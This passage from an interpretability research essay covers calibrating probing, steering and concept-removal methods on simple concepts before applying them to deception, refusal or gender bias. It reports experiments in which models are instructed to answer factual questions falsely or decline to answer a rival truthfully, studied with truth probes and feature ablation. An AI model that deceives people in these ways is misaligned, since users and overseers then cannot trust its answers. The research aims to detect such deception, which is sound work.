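People want to detect deception, control when a model refuses a request, and reduce gender bias. These concepts have disputed labels and many uses, and they are mixed with other information. A clean concept lacks these difficulties, so a method could pass every check on "walk" and still fail on deception. There is some sign of this in Pythia, where the difference of means controls verb number much better than it controls gender.

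A failure on a clean concept is much more informative than a pass, which guarantees little. INLP needed dozens of directions even for parity, which has exact labels and no stereotypes, so associations can't explain the large number, whereas they could for gender.

Calibration matters more because reading, steering and removing a concept seem to require different directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from a classifier's direction to the difference of means, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 cases across three models and ten layers, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for probing. The best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the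 steering used matching texts.

Steering along a direction may work even if the model doesn't need that direction, because a large enough push may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested both steering and deletion. Adding a certain direction produced a behaviour the paper calls derailing, and deleting it reduced derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it did change the wording of more than 40 responses in each half. The steering direction was therefore largely necessary in this experiment, but some derailing remained without it.

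Even a clean concept can fail a steering test. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 carefully controlled concepts with two values each, and steering had no effect on some that were present in the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 of them, steering worked even though applying the model's output weights to its activations didn't reveal the answer. In 3 others, this method revealed the answer but steering failed.

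A null result may also come from the test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones perfectly, but slightly steering the model along the probe's direction did not change how often it answered a rival truthfully. The model never answered the rival truthfully before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase.

A test of instructed deception shows that the features a probe reads can differ from those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions wrongly and split a truth probe's direction into SAE features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of answers. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The researchers had picked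 the first group partly for its influence on the answer, so its larger effect is not surprising. On data they had not used for the selection, the effects of the first two groups were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. The stronger evidence is that only 2 of the probe's top 16 features were among the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive.

Some broad concepts may have a simple representation. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text across a range of tasks, and that it also affects the model's behaviour outside toy examples.

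Before testing a method on a complex concept such as deception, researchers could start with a clean one such as "walk" and add one difficulty at a time. For example, they could make nouns more common in texts about sport, first 60% of the time, then 80%, then 95%. Kumar and colleagues varied correlation in this way to find out when INLP fails. Running the same tests on mean projection, LEACE or a steering method would show the level of correlation at which that method starts to give wrong results. Researchers could then measure how strongly deception or refusal correlates with other properties in a real dataset, and judge whether the method could work there.
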